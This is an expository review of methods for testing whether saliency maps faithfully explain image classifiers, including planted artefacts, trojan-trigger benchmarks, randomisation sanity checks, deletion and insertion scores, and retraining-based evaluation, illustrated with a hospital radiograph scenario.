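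In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied how visible the artefact was. They trained 20 networks per artefact, in groups of five whose artefacts covered the same region but differed in strength. The watermark's lettering ranged from 7 to 15 pixels high, and the share of pixels replaced by noise ranged from 2% to 10%. A good map should mark a weak artefact as fully as a strong one, provided that the network relies on both. SHAP's attribution to the watermark rose with the size of the lettering, which is a problem because people need the map most when they can't see the feature themselves. The other methods showed no consistent rise, but they hadn't marked even the strong artefacts reliably. The weakest artefacts were also not necessarily faint, since lettering 7 pixels high is small but legible, and random colours in 2% of a stripe's pixels look like specks.

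Unlike in the cases so far, the bird itself carries some information when r is above 0.5, so the artefact's correct share of the credit is a range. Suppose r is 0.7 and the network is always right. The original picture alone allows an accuracy of at most 70%, and guessing gives 50%. Under the Shapley rule, the artefact adds 50 percentage points of accuracy if it comes first and at least 30 if it comes after the bird, an average of at least 40. The bird adds at most 20 points if it comes first and none if it comes second, an average of at most 10. The artefact should therefore get at least 80% of the credit, or at least 1.5 − r in general.

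Zhou and colleagues trained 120 networks with r between 0.5 and 1. SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell as r rose, as it should, but its attribution to the other artefacts showed no such trend. They find this troubling because SHAP approximates Shapley values. The contradiction is less strict than it seems, because their calculation divides accuracy over a whole data set, while SHAP divides the output for a single image.

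### A hospital tag, a blurred background and 200 people

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether someone who did not know about the planted feature would find it. They used hand radiographs sorted into five age groups, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection they gave one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the feature, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class it was planted in. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three features.

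They then defined three measures. Each compares two images by structural similarity, on which two unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious model's map of an image that contains the feature with a mask of the feature. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of the spurious and the normal model on images without the feature. A high value means that someone who has only such images gets no warning.
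- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of the two models on images that contain the feature. A variant compares the normal model's map with the mask. High values are bad, because the normal model ignores the feature.

The table gives the main results for hand radiographs. Guided backpropagation is a gradient map whose backward pass also discards negative values at every ReLU.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
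| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag: spurious model's map and mask | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: normal model's map and mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: both models' maps, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur: spurious model's map and mask | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: both models' maps, images without the blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The first and fourth rows seem to show that maps find a visible tag and miss a blurred background. However, the paper's appendix gives different figures for the same radiographs. Under the heading "SISM-GT", it lists values of 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92 for the blur, roughly three to seven times as high as those in the table. The label probably stands for the spurious model's map of a spurious image, compared with the ground truth, which would make it the same measure. For the tag, the appendix gives 0.68,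 0.74, 0.62 and 0.92, close to the first row, so a change of measure doesn't obviously explain the gap in the blur values. The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets, and its conclusions follow the lower blur values.

Even if the low values are correct, they may overstate the failure. The mask for the blur covers the whole background, but a network can probably detect sharpness only where there are edges. A faithful map might therefore mark a few contours and leave the rest dark, so it would look very different from the solid mask. Attr% avoids this problem because it measures only how much of the attribution lies inside the region.

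The low values in the third row also need careful interpretation. On films without the tag, the gradient maps of the two models had a similarity of only 0.37. This does not necessarily indicate a problem, because two normal models that started training from different random weights could also produce different maps, and a user has no normal model to compare with anyway. Guided backpropagation, with a similarity of 0.75, would give almost no sign that anything was wrong.

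Adebayo and colleagues also tested the concept methods TCAV and ACE. TCAV showed that a model relied on the tag or the stripes if the user thought to test for them, but it worked poorly for the blur even when the user tested for it. When they tested only ordinary anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish the spurious model's scores from the normal model's. ACE cuts images into segments to find concepts, so no one has to name them in advance. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

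To see how people use these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants judged dog-breed classifiers using SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a list of the most influential training images, or the predictions alone. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that there might be spurious signals. All participants rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

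| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who didn't know about the signals never clearly rejected a spurious model, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who knew, only the TCAV users did. SmoothGrad was of some use. Its users rated the spurious model 3 and the normal one 4, while people who saw no explanation and didn't know about the signals rated both 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital could hardly withdraw a model over a neutral rating. Most participants were not specialists in the images they judged, so the results don't show how radiologists would do with radiographs.

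### Maps that mark what the model ignores

The second row of the radiograph table shows that even for models that ignored the tag, the maps resembled its mask with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the mask better for models that ignored the tag (0.76) than for models that used it (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted on one of those maps would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

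In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained networks on three versions of the set. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each class did, and in the third, no image had one. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, because their area under the ROC curve was 0.92 on similar images but fell to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer indicated the class.

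Clark and colleagues then drew maps of the same test images with and without the watermark, using five methods that included integrated gradients and a version of SHAP. All five highlighted the watermark regardless of how the network had been trained. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the relative credit its area received. Whether it had indicated the class during training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. The watermark also got substantially less credit when they encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones, which fits the earlier point about methods that multiply by the pixel value.

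Some of that credit may be legitimate. The networks that never saw a watermark in training had an area under the curve of 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the test images had one, so the watermark did disturb their predictions. A network trained on the second version might need to detect the watermark to discount it. Clark and colleagues mostly ask whether the marked feature is informative about the label, but a faithful map can mark an uninformative feature if it affects the model's output. Still, a network that depends on the watermark should give it far more weight than one that is only disturbed by it, and the maps barely reflected this difference.

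A cleaner test would use a feature that has no effect on the output at all. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, manufacture one with the help of the network itself. They start from an image of random noise and place two patches on it. An optimisation procedure adjusts the pixels of the first patch until it produces a high score for some class a. It adjusts the second patch to do the same for a class b while keeping this quantity as small as possible:

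(Sₐ(both patches) − Sₐ(first patch only))² + (Sₐ(second patch only) − Sₐ(no patch))².

If the result is close to zero, adding or removing the second patch leaves the score of class a unchanged, whether or not the first patch is there. The map for class a should then give the second patch, the null feature, no credit. Khakzar and colleagues generated 1,000 such images and computed an average score for each method, which the paper defines as the null patch's share of all credit, so lower is better. Extremal perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves a prediction, scored 0.047 and Grad-CAM 0.135. Integrated gradients scored 0.534, gradient maps 0.835 and DeepSHAP, another version of SHAP, 1.03. A share would not normally exceed 1, so the figures may be ratios between the credit given to the null patch and to the patch that matters.

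The gradient map scores poorly partly because of how the test defines importance. A gradient can be large even if removing the whole patch doesn't change the network's output. Noise images with synthetic patches are also very different from the network's training images.

Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, also works on earlier layers, where the cells are finer. A radiologist would want these finer maps for a spot of 6 by 6 pixels. But the null-feature score was 0.453 at the deepest layer and between 0.815 and 0.906 at the three earlier ones, so the finer maps gave about twice as much credit to a patch that didn't matter.

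Extremal perturbation did best on the null feature but had trouble with duplicates. When either of two patches was enough to produce the full score, it tended to mark only one. On a film with two tags, the radiologists might cover the marked one and not understand why the prediction stayed the same.

### Hidden triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted trigger that an attacker trains a network to respond to, such as a small sticker that switches the output to a chosen class. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used trojans to compare interpretability tools and concluded that saliency methods have difficulty identifying triggers even in images that contain them.

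One version of the test compared 16 off-the-shelf methods by the average absolute difference between each map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but only one, a fairly simple method from 2013, consistently beat a blank map. However, a map can mark the trigger clearly and still score worse than a blank one. If the trigger covers 1% of the image, the blank map has an average error of 0.01. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but has a faint haze of 0.02 everywhere else has an error of almost 0.02, while a map that marks a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else has an error just below 0.01. The result shows that the maps contain a lot of haze, but a person might still have spotted the trigger in many of them.

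Saliency maps are worse at showing triggers that are not compact. *MISA* (2021), which proposes a defence against trojans, reports that pixel-level maps approximate spread-out triggers poorly and do not help with smooth patterns or photo filters. Grad-CAM maps did even worse. When the researchers kept only the brightest part of a Grad-CAM map, they extracted ordinary image content and missed the main part of the trigger.

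The most favourable evidence for faint features comes from *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which includes triggers that people cannot see. The benchmark restores the pixels that a map ranks highest to their clean values and measures how far the score for the attacker's class falls. Fine-grained gradient methods, including those that integrate gradients, did extremely well on invisible triggers, while methods related to Grad-CAM failed to capture triggers made of individual pixels. Some saliency methods can evidently detect faint features, even though integrated gradients obscured the faint pattern in the previous section's linear model.

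It is less clear how much the map helped. The benchmark left out one kind of invisible trigger on large images because restoring random pixels was enough to break it. If a trigger is that fragile, even a mediocre map can score well. And the success helps a program that repairs images but not a radiologist, who would still see only scattered dots.

### Scrambling the model

Planting a feature means training a new model. Another check takes less compute because it keeps the data unchanged and randomizes the weights of an existing model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) argues that the weights hold everything the model has learned, so a map that stays the same when they are randomized cannot explain what the model learned.

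To run the test, the experimenter replaces all the weights with random numbers at once, randomizes them layer by layer, or randomizes one layer and keeps the others. In a related test, the experimenter trains a second model on shuffled labels. In each case the experimenter compares the new map with the original. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the comparison used rank correlation, structural similarity and the correlation between histograms of gradients. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM both failed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two methods fully passed and that some metrics showed a clear change where the maps looked nearly identical.

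Later work questioned whether failing the check means that a method ignores the model. On a picture of one white digit against black, nearly any method will mark the strokes, because there is nothing else to mark. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, because it highlighted the right object for the trained models and gave a visibly different map for a random model. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that the original comparison ignored the signs of the scores, and that methods can fail for reasons other than insensitivity to the model.

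A pass means even less, because a program that fills the map with new random numbers on every run would also pass. Gradient maps, one of the two methods that fully passed in 2018, did badly on the null feature. The test is still useful for ruling out methods that only detect edges, but given the results on the multi-object images, the hospital should run it on its own films and task.

### From planted features to natural ones

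Planted features are probably easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trojan tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the output, which may make trojans much easier to find than real bugs. A model that learned a shortcut by accident would probably combine it with many other cues.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested saliency maps on models that combine cues. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, with a letter, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4 placed at random positions on a black background. The small box covers 0.4% of the image. They trained networks on seven rules and checked that each network followed its rule by using images that differed in a single object. A simple rule was "yes if the large box is present". A complex one was "if the small box is present, go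 by the large box, and otherwise go by the letter". They counted a map as a success if more than half of its attribution fell on the objects that mattered.

On the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but gradient maps and SmoothGrad did not. Performance fell as more irrelevant objects appeared, even though the rule stayed the same. On the complex rules, average performance was mostly below one half, and with one exception, no method succeeded on every kind of image for any rule. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network followed. Results got worse when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. They regard their results as a rough upper bound on how well the methods can do on real images.

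Newer tests keep the known answer but use more cluttered images. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, some of them very small, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background is unrelated to the class, so any attribution to it is an error. But the test treats the whole shape as the correct answer, and a network might well recognise a triangle from one corner. A map that marked only that corner would then be faithful but score poorly.

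*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) examines maps of models that detect AI-generated images, where the relevant traces may be subtle. It reports a negative result for off-the-shelf methods, but only for this task, since several of them beat a random baseline when the model classifies ordinary objects. It also warns that a few attractive examples cannot show whether a map is informative or simply favours certain positions. Tests with planted features need the same precaution, because a map that always highlighted the middle of the picture would do well on the bird photographs with the dimmed centre.

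If planted features are easier to find than natural ones, a method that misses them will probably miss natural ones too, though I would not treat this as a rule.

Learning about birds does not help a model predict coin-toss labels, so a method might do better on a model trained for an ordinary task. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly a failure on their own benchmark counts against a tool.

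A success is harder to interpret, since a map may mark a planted watermark only because the watermark is conspicuous. Clark and colleagues therefore want researchers to re-examine earlier successes. Researchers can check a success by comparing the model's map with one from a control model that ignores the watermark. If both maps mark the watermark equally strongly, the success was a coincidence.

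Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a map method on planted features before using it to interpret a real model. The hospital could label films at random, paste its tag at its real size so that only the tag predicts the label, and train a model on them. For the control, it could train a second model on films with the tag pasted at random and check that adding or removing the tag doesn't change that model's predictions. Comparing the two models' maps would then show whether the method can distinguish a model that uses the tag from one that doesn't. The result would hold for that tag and that type of network. For a scanner pattern that nobody has identified, the hospital would have to plant something it considered similar, without knowing whether it was similar enough.

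## Removing pixels in order of importance

A removal test deletes pixels from an image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and measures how far the pneumonia score falls. If those pixels drove the score, it should fall quickly. As with planted features, nobody has to recognise what the map marks. But a removal test also doesn't require the experimenter to guess in advance which feature matters, and it works on the hospital's own classifier and films.

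Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the best-known version in *RISE* because they objected to the usual practice of comparing a map with a box people drew around the object. On a photograph of a car, this comparison penalises a map that marks the road, even if the model recognised the car by the road.

A removal test doesn't identify the feature, though. If a map that marks scattered dots passes, the hospital learns that those pixels matter to the model, but not why. The altered film is also out of distribution, which alone may lower the score. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call this a major concern in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, and some researchers retrain the model on altered images to avoid it.

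### Deletion and insertion

In supplementary material to their paper, Petsiuk and colleagues set out the deletion score step by step:

1. Run the model on the image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the N pixels that the map ranks highest to zero, run the model again and record the new probability.
3. Repeat with the next N pixels until the whole image is black.
4. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed. This is the deletion curve, and the area under it is the score.

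A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels N at a time, most important first, and a large area is then good.

Take a model with three inputs, f = 4a + 2b + c, where every input is 1 and removing an input sets it to 0. A faithful map ranks a first, then b, then c. Removing them in that order gives scores of 7, 3, 1 and 0. If each step has a width of 1, the area under the curve is

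(7 + 3)/2 + (3 + 1)/2 + (1 + 0)/2 = 7.5.

A map with the reverse order gives 7, 6, 4 and 0, and an area of 13.5. Every other order falls between these two.

Inserting a, b and c in turn, starting from zeros, gives 0, 4, 6 and 7, with an area of 13.5. For this model the insertion area is always 21 minus the deletion area, so the two tests always give the same ranking of any two maps. This holds only because each input adds the same amount to the output regardless of the others.

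The choice of output also affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues plot the probability, whereas *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) uses the raw class score. Suppose f is the score of one of two classes and the other class stays at 0. Scores of 7, 3, 1 and 0 then become probabilities of 99.9%, 95.3%, 73.1% and 50%. The area is 2.43 for the right order and 2.73 for the reverse, which is only 12% larger, compared with 80% for the raw scores. If the probability is plotted, a good map and a bad one may therefore have similar areas on films where the classifier is very confident.

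Many papers report the area over the curve instead, abbreviated AOPC. It is the average fall in the score over L removal steps:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [S(x) − S(xₖ)], summed from k = 0 to L,

where xₖ is the film after k steps. In the example, the right order gives (0 + 4 + 6 + 7)/4 = 4.25 and the reverse gives 2.75, so high is good. L need not cover the whole image. Gevaert and colleagues stop after at most 15% of the pixels, to limit how far the images drift from anything the model has seen. The size of each step matters as well, especially for a feature of a few pixels.

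Both tests use only the order of the pixels. A map that gives a, b and c credits of 4, 2 and 1 gets the same deletion score as one that gives them 100, 2 and 1.

### Three claims about the marked pixels

A radiologist who sees the tag highlighted might conclude that the score would fall without the tag, or that the tag is enough to produce the score. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that classify text, introduced a measure for each of these claims. Applied to images, with R as the set of marked pixels, they are

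Comprehensiveness = S(x) − S(x without R)

Sufficiency = S(x) − S(x with only R).

In the original definitions, S is the probability of the predicted class. Comprehensiveness tests whether the score depends on the marked pixels when the rest of the film is in place, and a high value is good. Sufficiency tests whether the marked pixels support the score on their own. Despite its name, a low value is good, because the score drops little when all the other pixels are removed.

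*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) describes deletion as a test of necessity and insertion as a test of sufficiency. In effect, deletion measures comprehensiveness for larger and larger sets of pixels and averages the results, and insertion does the same for sufficiency.

Neither measure checks the numbers on the map. Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), does:

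Infidelity = average over I of (Σ φᵢIᵢ − [S(x) − S(x − I)])².

I is a change to the film, drawn at random from a family of changes chosen by the experimenter. φᵢ is the map's score for pixel i, taken as the effect on S of changing that pixel by one unit. The sum is the fall in the score that the map predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Infidelity measures the error in these predictions, so a low value is good. Many maps have an arbitrary scale, so Gevaert and colleagues first multiply each one by the factor that fits best.

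The result depends heavily on the family of changes. In the model f = 4a + 2b + c, a map that gives a, b and c scores of 1, 2 and 4 has the worst possible deletion score. But if the only change in the family removes all three inputs at once, the map's infidelity is 0, because its scores add up to 7 and the output falls by 7. If the changes remove one input at a time, the map's errors are 3, 0 and 3, and its infidelity is 6. The all-at-once version only checks that the map's scores add up to the full difference in the model's output, which is the completeness property of integrated gradients.

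### One film, three winners

In a model whose inputs interact, the three measures can favour different maps. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model of four inputs, which could stand for four patches of a film. The full film scores 20. Removing patch 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. With only two patches left, the film scores as follows:

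- patches 1 and 2: 1
- patches 2 and 3: 7
- patches 3 and 4: 6
- patches 1 and 4: 5

Patch 1 thus contributes a lot when the other three are present, but patches 1 and 2 contribute almost nothing by themselves. The table compares three maps of this film. The marked patches for comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the two with the highest credit. Infidelity is computed by removing one patch at a time.

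| Map | Credit for patches 1 to 4 | Marked patches | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Map A scores best on infidelity, B on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness. Nothing in the example is random, so more data would not change the result. A's perfect infidelity score also doesn't guarantee that its credits predict the effect of removing patches together. They imply that removing patches 3 and 4 would lower the model's output by 3 points, but it drops by 19.

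Something similar happens with photographs. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) introduces a method whose maps are sharper than those of RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed along with the deletion and insertion tests. RISE runs the model on many randomly masked copies of an image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. Its spread-out maps did especially well on insertion, while the sharper maps did best on deletion. This may be because removing a few crucial pixels can be enough to disrupt a prediction, but restoring it takes a larger part of the object.

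Deletion and insertion also track the score of only one class. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that such tests suit the question "why husky?" but not "why husky rather than shih-tzu?". For the second question, they remove the pixels that are supposed to favour one class over the other and track the difference between the two probabilities. Gevaert and colleagues instead count how many pixels must be removed before the model's prediction changes. If the hospital's classifier also recognised a collapsed lung, removing some pixels might hardly affect the pneumonia score but raise the score for collapse enough to change the diagnosis. A deletion curve of the raw pneumonia score would not show that change.

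### Is faithfulness incompletely specified?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the definition of faithfulness is incompletely specified. They treat faithfulness as a kind of accuracy, which can only be judged against a definite claim, and a map doesn't come with one. People can read a map as a list of pixels the score depends on, as a set of pixels that is enough to produce the score, or as a prediction of how the score will change. The definition requires the claim to be accurate but doesn't specify the claim, so they don't think that one of the three measures must be the correct one.

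Someone who uses a test therefore has to justify three choices:

- **The comparisons.** The tester decides which altered films to compare with the original. Comprehensiveness compares one film, with the marked pixels removed, while AOPC uses a whole series.
- **The assessment rule.** The tester decides which response counts in the map's favour. It could be a large fall in the score, a high score on the pixels that remain, or a close match between the predicted and the observed change.
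- **The aggregation.** The tester decides how to combine the results into one number. Most tests take an average and some a correlation.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing tests in this form, which shows that Comprehensiveness and AOPC have the same assessment rule and differ only in their comparisons.

Their main application is consumer credit. A US lender that refuses a loan has to state the principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing them by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the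 score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

This counts against the Shapley rule if the notice is meant to help applicants find errors, but it doesn't show that another rule is better. A rule based on single corrections would name neither of two problems if each is enough to trigger a penalty, because fixing only one changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of rule open. They do favour comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why this application fell short.

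Likewise, if the hospital plans to stop printing tags and wants to know whether the classifier will still work, it should test dependence by removing the tag from tagged films. If it worries that a tag could produce a diagnosis on a healthy patient's film, it needs to know whether the tag alone is enough to do so. The hospital would also have to justify how it aggregates the results, because an average over all films could hide a problem that affects only the few from intensive care.

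*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts with images close to the original, while its version of insertion starts with a black image. This is a reason to trust deletion's measurements more, but it wouldn't help a hospital that needs to know whether the tag is sufficient.

### Are the tests unreliable?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, interpret the disagreement less charitably. They borrow a principle from psychological testing that a measure must be consistent to be valid, though consistency alone does not make it valid. They check whether removal tests are consistent on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, using one network with 86% accuracy.

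They compared four saliency methods, including gradient maps and a version of SHAP, with an edge detector that ignores the network. They ran one test, AOPC, twice, removing the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first. In the second run, a good map should make the network's output fall slowly, so a low AOPC is good. The other test removed single pixels and calculated the correlation between each pixel's score on the map and the resulting fall in the output. They replaced removed pixels with either the data set's average colour or a random colour.

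Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, to check whether a test ranked the methods in the same order on every image. Alpha is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones, and values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, partly because the edge detector consistently ranked near the bottom in that test. Without it, the highest value was 0.37. The hospital therefore could not assume that the method with the best average would give the best map of the next patient's film.

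The tests also disagreed with each other. Removing the most relevant pixels first ranked either SHAP or gradient times input (each pixel's gradient multiplied by its value) highest, depending on what replaced the removed pixels. Removing the least relevant pixels first roughly reversed the ranking and put the edge detector among the best. The correlation between the single-pixel test and AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for gradient maps.

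Tomsett and colleagues conclude that their tests were unreliable for their network, and they call the results an illustration rather than a general finding about such tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws a broader lesson from their work and recommends using several different tests, treating none as authoritative, and reporting where they disagree. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover how to act on the disagreement. The hospital should choose the test that matches its purpose if the tests address different claims, and fix or discard them if they are poor measurements of the same thing.

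### Telling the two explanations apart

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests define different quantities, rather than being noisy measurements of one, because their scheme reproduces each test exactly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because two badly designed thermometers can follow different formulas and still be meant to measure the same temperature. Their argument that accuracy requires a definite claim is better. They also accept that some choices, such as the replacement value, may be part of the claim in one setting and a source of error in another.

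We can compare the explanations for the disagreement by changing a detail of a test without changing the claim it checks. If the disagreement is mostly noise from such details, two versions of one test should agree about as poorly as two different tests. Gevaert and colleagues studied a larger set of methods and tests on eight collections of images, and found low correlations between most pairs of different tests. But on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, versions of the same test that replaced pixels with constant, blurred or random values had correlations of 0.54 to 0.92. Tomsett and colleagues found a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.77 between their two versions of AOPC. These results favour the view that the tests measure different things.

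The correlations aren't conclusive, because two versions of a test remove the same pixels in the same order and can share the same errors. They may also reflect the images more than the maps. If a film's score drops sharply at the slightest change, any map will look good when the most relevant pixels are removed first and bad when the least relevant are removed first. That could explain why SHAP's AOPC values for the two orders had a correlation of 0.77. A high value is good for one order and bad for the other, so if the correlation uses the raw values, SHAP tended to fail one test on the images where it passed the other.

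Part of the reversed ranking has a more specific cause. SHAP and gradient times input give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, and Tomsett and colleagues removed the most negative pixels first. If the map is right, removing them should raise the probability of that class. But on 59% of the images that probability was already about 99% or more, so it could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images where it was lower, both methods beat a random order. Removing pixels in this order treated evidence against the class as if it were irrelevant, which fits Shanklin and colleagues' argument that a test has to match what the map is supposed to mean.

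The edge detector's success fits their argument less well. Tomsett and colleagues explain that the edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. The network may not need those areas, in which case the low scores are correct, but only by luck.

A test might rank the methods differently on each image, and so have a low alpha, because the measurement is noisy or because different methods work better on different images. Repeating the test on the same image can separate the two. Gevaert and colleagues did this 100 times on each of 256 images with a test called Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of pixels and compares the fall in the score with the sum of their credits. On large images, random variation made up a much larger share of the results when the test removed individual pixels than when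 it removed whole segments. So at least some of the inconsistency is noise, which a better design can reduce.

The most direct evidence would come from models whose rules the experimenter knows. In a model like f = 4a + 2b + c, the correct map should score best on deletion, insertion and infidelity, so any disagreement between the tests would come from the measurement. For a model like the four-patch film, the experimenter can work out in advance which map should score best on each test. If the tests disagreed as predicted, they would be correctly measuring different claims.

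The hospital could try something similar with its planted tag. When coin tosses decide the labels and only one class carries a tag, the tag should be both necessary and sufficient for the prediction on a tagged film. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency should then both rank a map that marks the tag above one that marks the lung, and a test that ranked them the other way would be faulty. Passing would be only limited evidence that the tests work on ordinary films. Tomsett and colleagues tried artificial images with known rules in early experiments, but they had to use very simple models, and the results did not match what they later found with more complex ones.

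## What replaces the removed pixels

A removal test has to fill the removed pixels with something, because the network's input must have a value at every position. Suppose the hospital paints the tag on a film black and the predicted probability of pneumonia falls from 90% to 40%. The model may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may have reacted to a black rectangle unlike anything in its training data. The drop alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the same is true of every point on a deletion curve.

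Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of the normal photographs correctly got only 0.5% of the altered ones right, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed to recognise the objects, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input.

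Other replacement values also have problems. Air appears black on a radiograph, so a black patch over the lung might look like a sign of disease. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2022) describes a trade-off for blur. A slight blur creates almost no artefacts but removes hardly any information, while a strong blur removes more but turns the patch into a flat smear.

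### Putting a limit on the artefact

Brocki and Chung try to work out how much of the fall in accuracy is an artefact. They blur pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and measure the area above each accuracy curve (F and U, respectively). Each area is the sum of a part due to lost information and a part due to artefacts, and only the sum can be measured.

They then repeat both runs with the maps swapped between images, so that the map of a dog might decide which pixels of a car to blur. Such a map should contain no information about the car, so both orders should remove about the same amount of information. Any difference between the two new areas, Fˢ − Uˢ, must then come from artefacts. This gives a limit on the artefact part of F:

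F_A ≤ U + Fˢ − Uˢ.

U enters the formula because the artefacts in the second order cannot exceed the whole fall in that order.

With up to 20% of the pixels blurred, SmoothGrad had an F of 6.0 (areas multiplied by 100), of which artefacts made up at most 0.2. The gradient map had an F of 3.8, with at most 0.4 from artefacts, and a random ranking had 2.1, with at most 0.8 from artefacts. Even if artefacts made up the full 0.2, SmoothGrad removed more information than the gradient map did.

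The method's weak point is its assumption that a swapped map causes artefacts as strong as those from the image's own map. Blur changes an image most where there are edges, and a map that fits the object probably covers more edges than a map borrowed from another picture, so the true artefact could exceed the limit. Still, the method takes little compute, and the hospital could at least use it to detect when its fill caused most of the fall.

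### Training a new model on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more radical remedy called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
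5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A low accuracy counts in the map's favour. The fill no longer surprises the network, because every training image contains it.

On three large collections of photographs, three popular methods (gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

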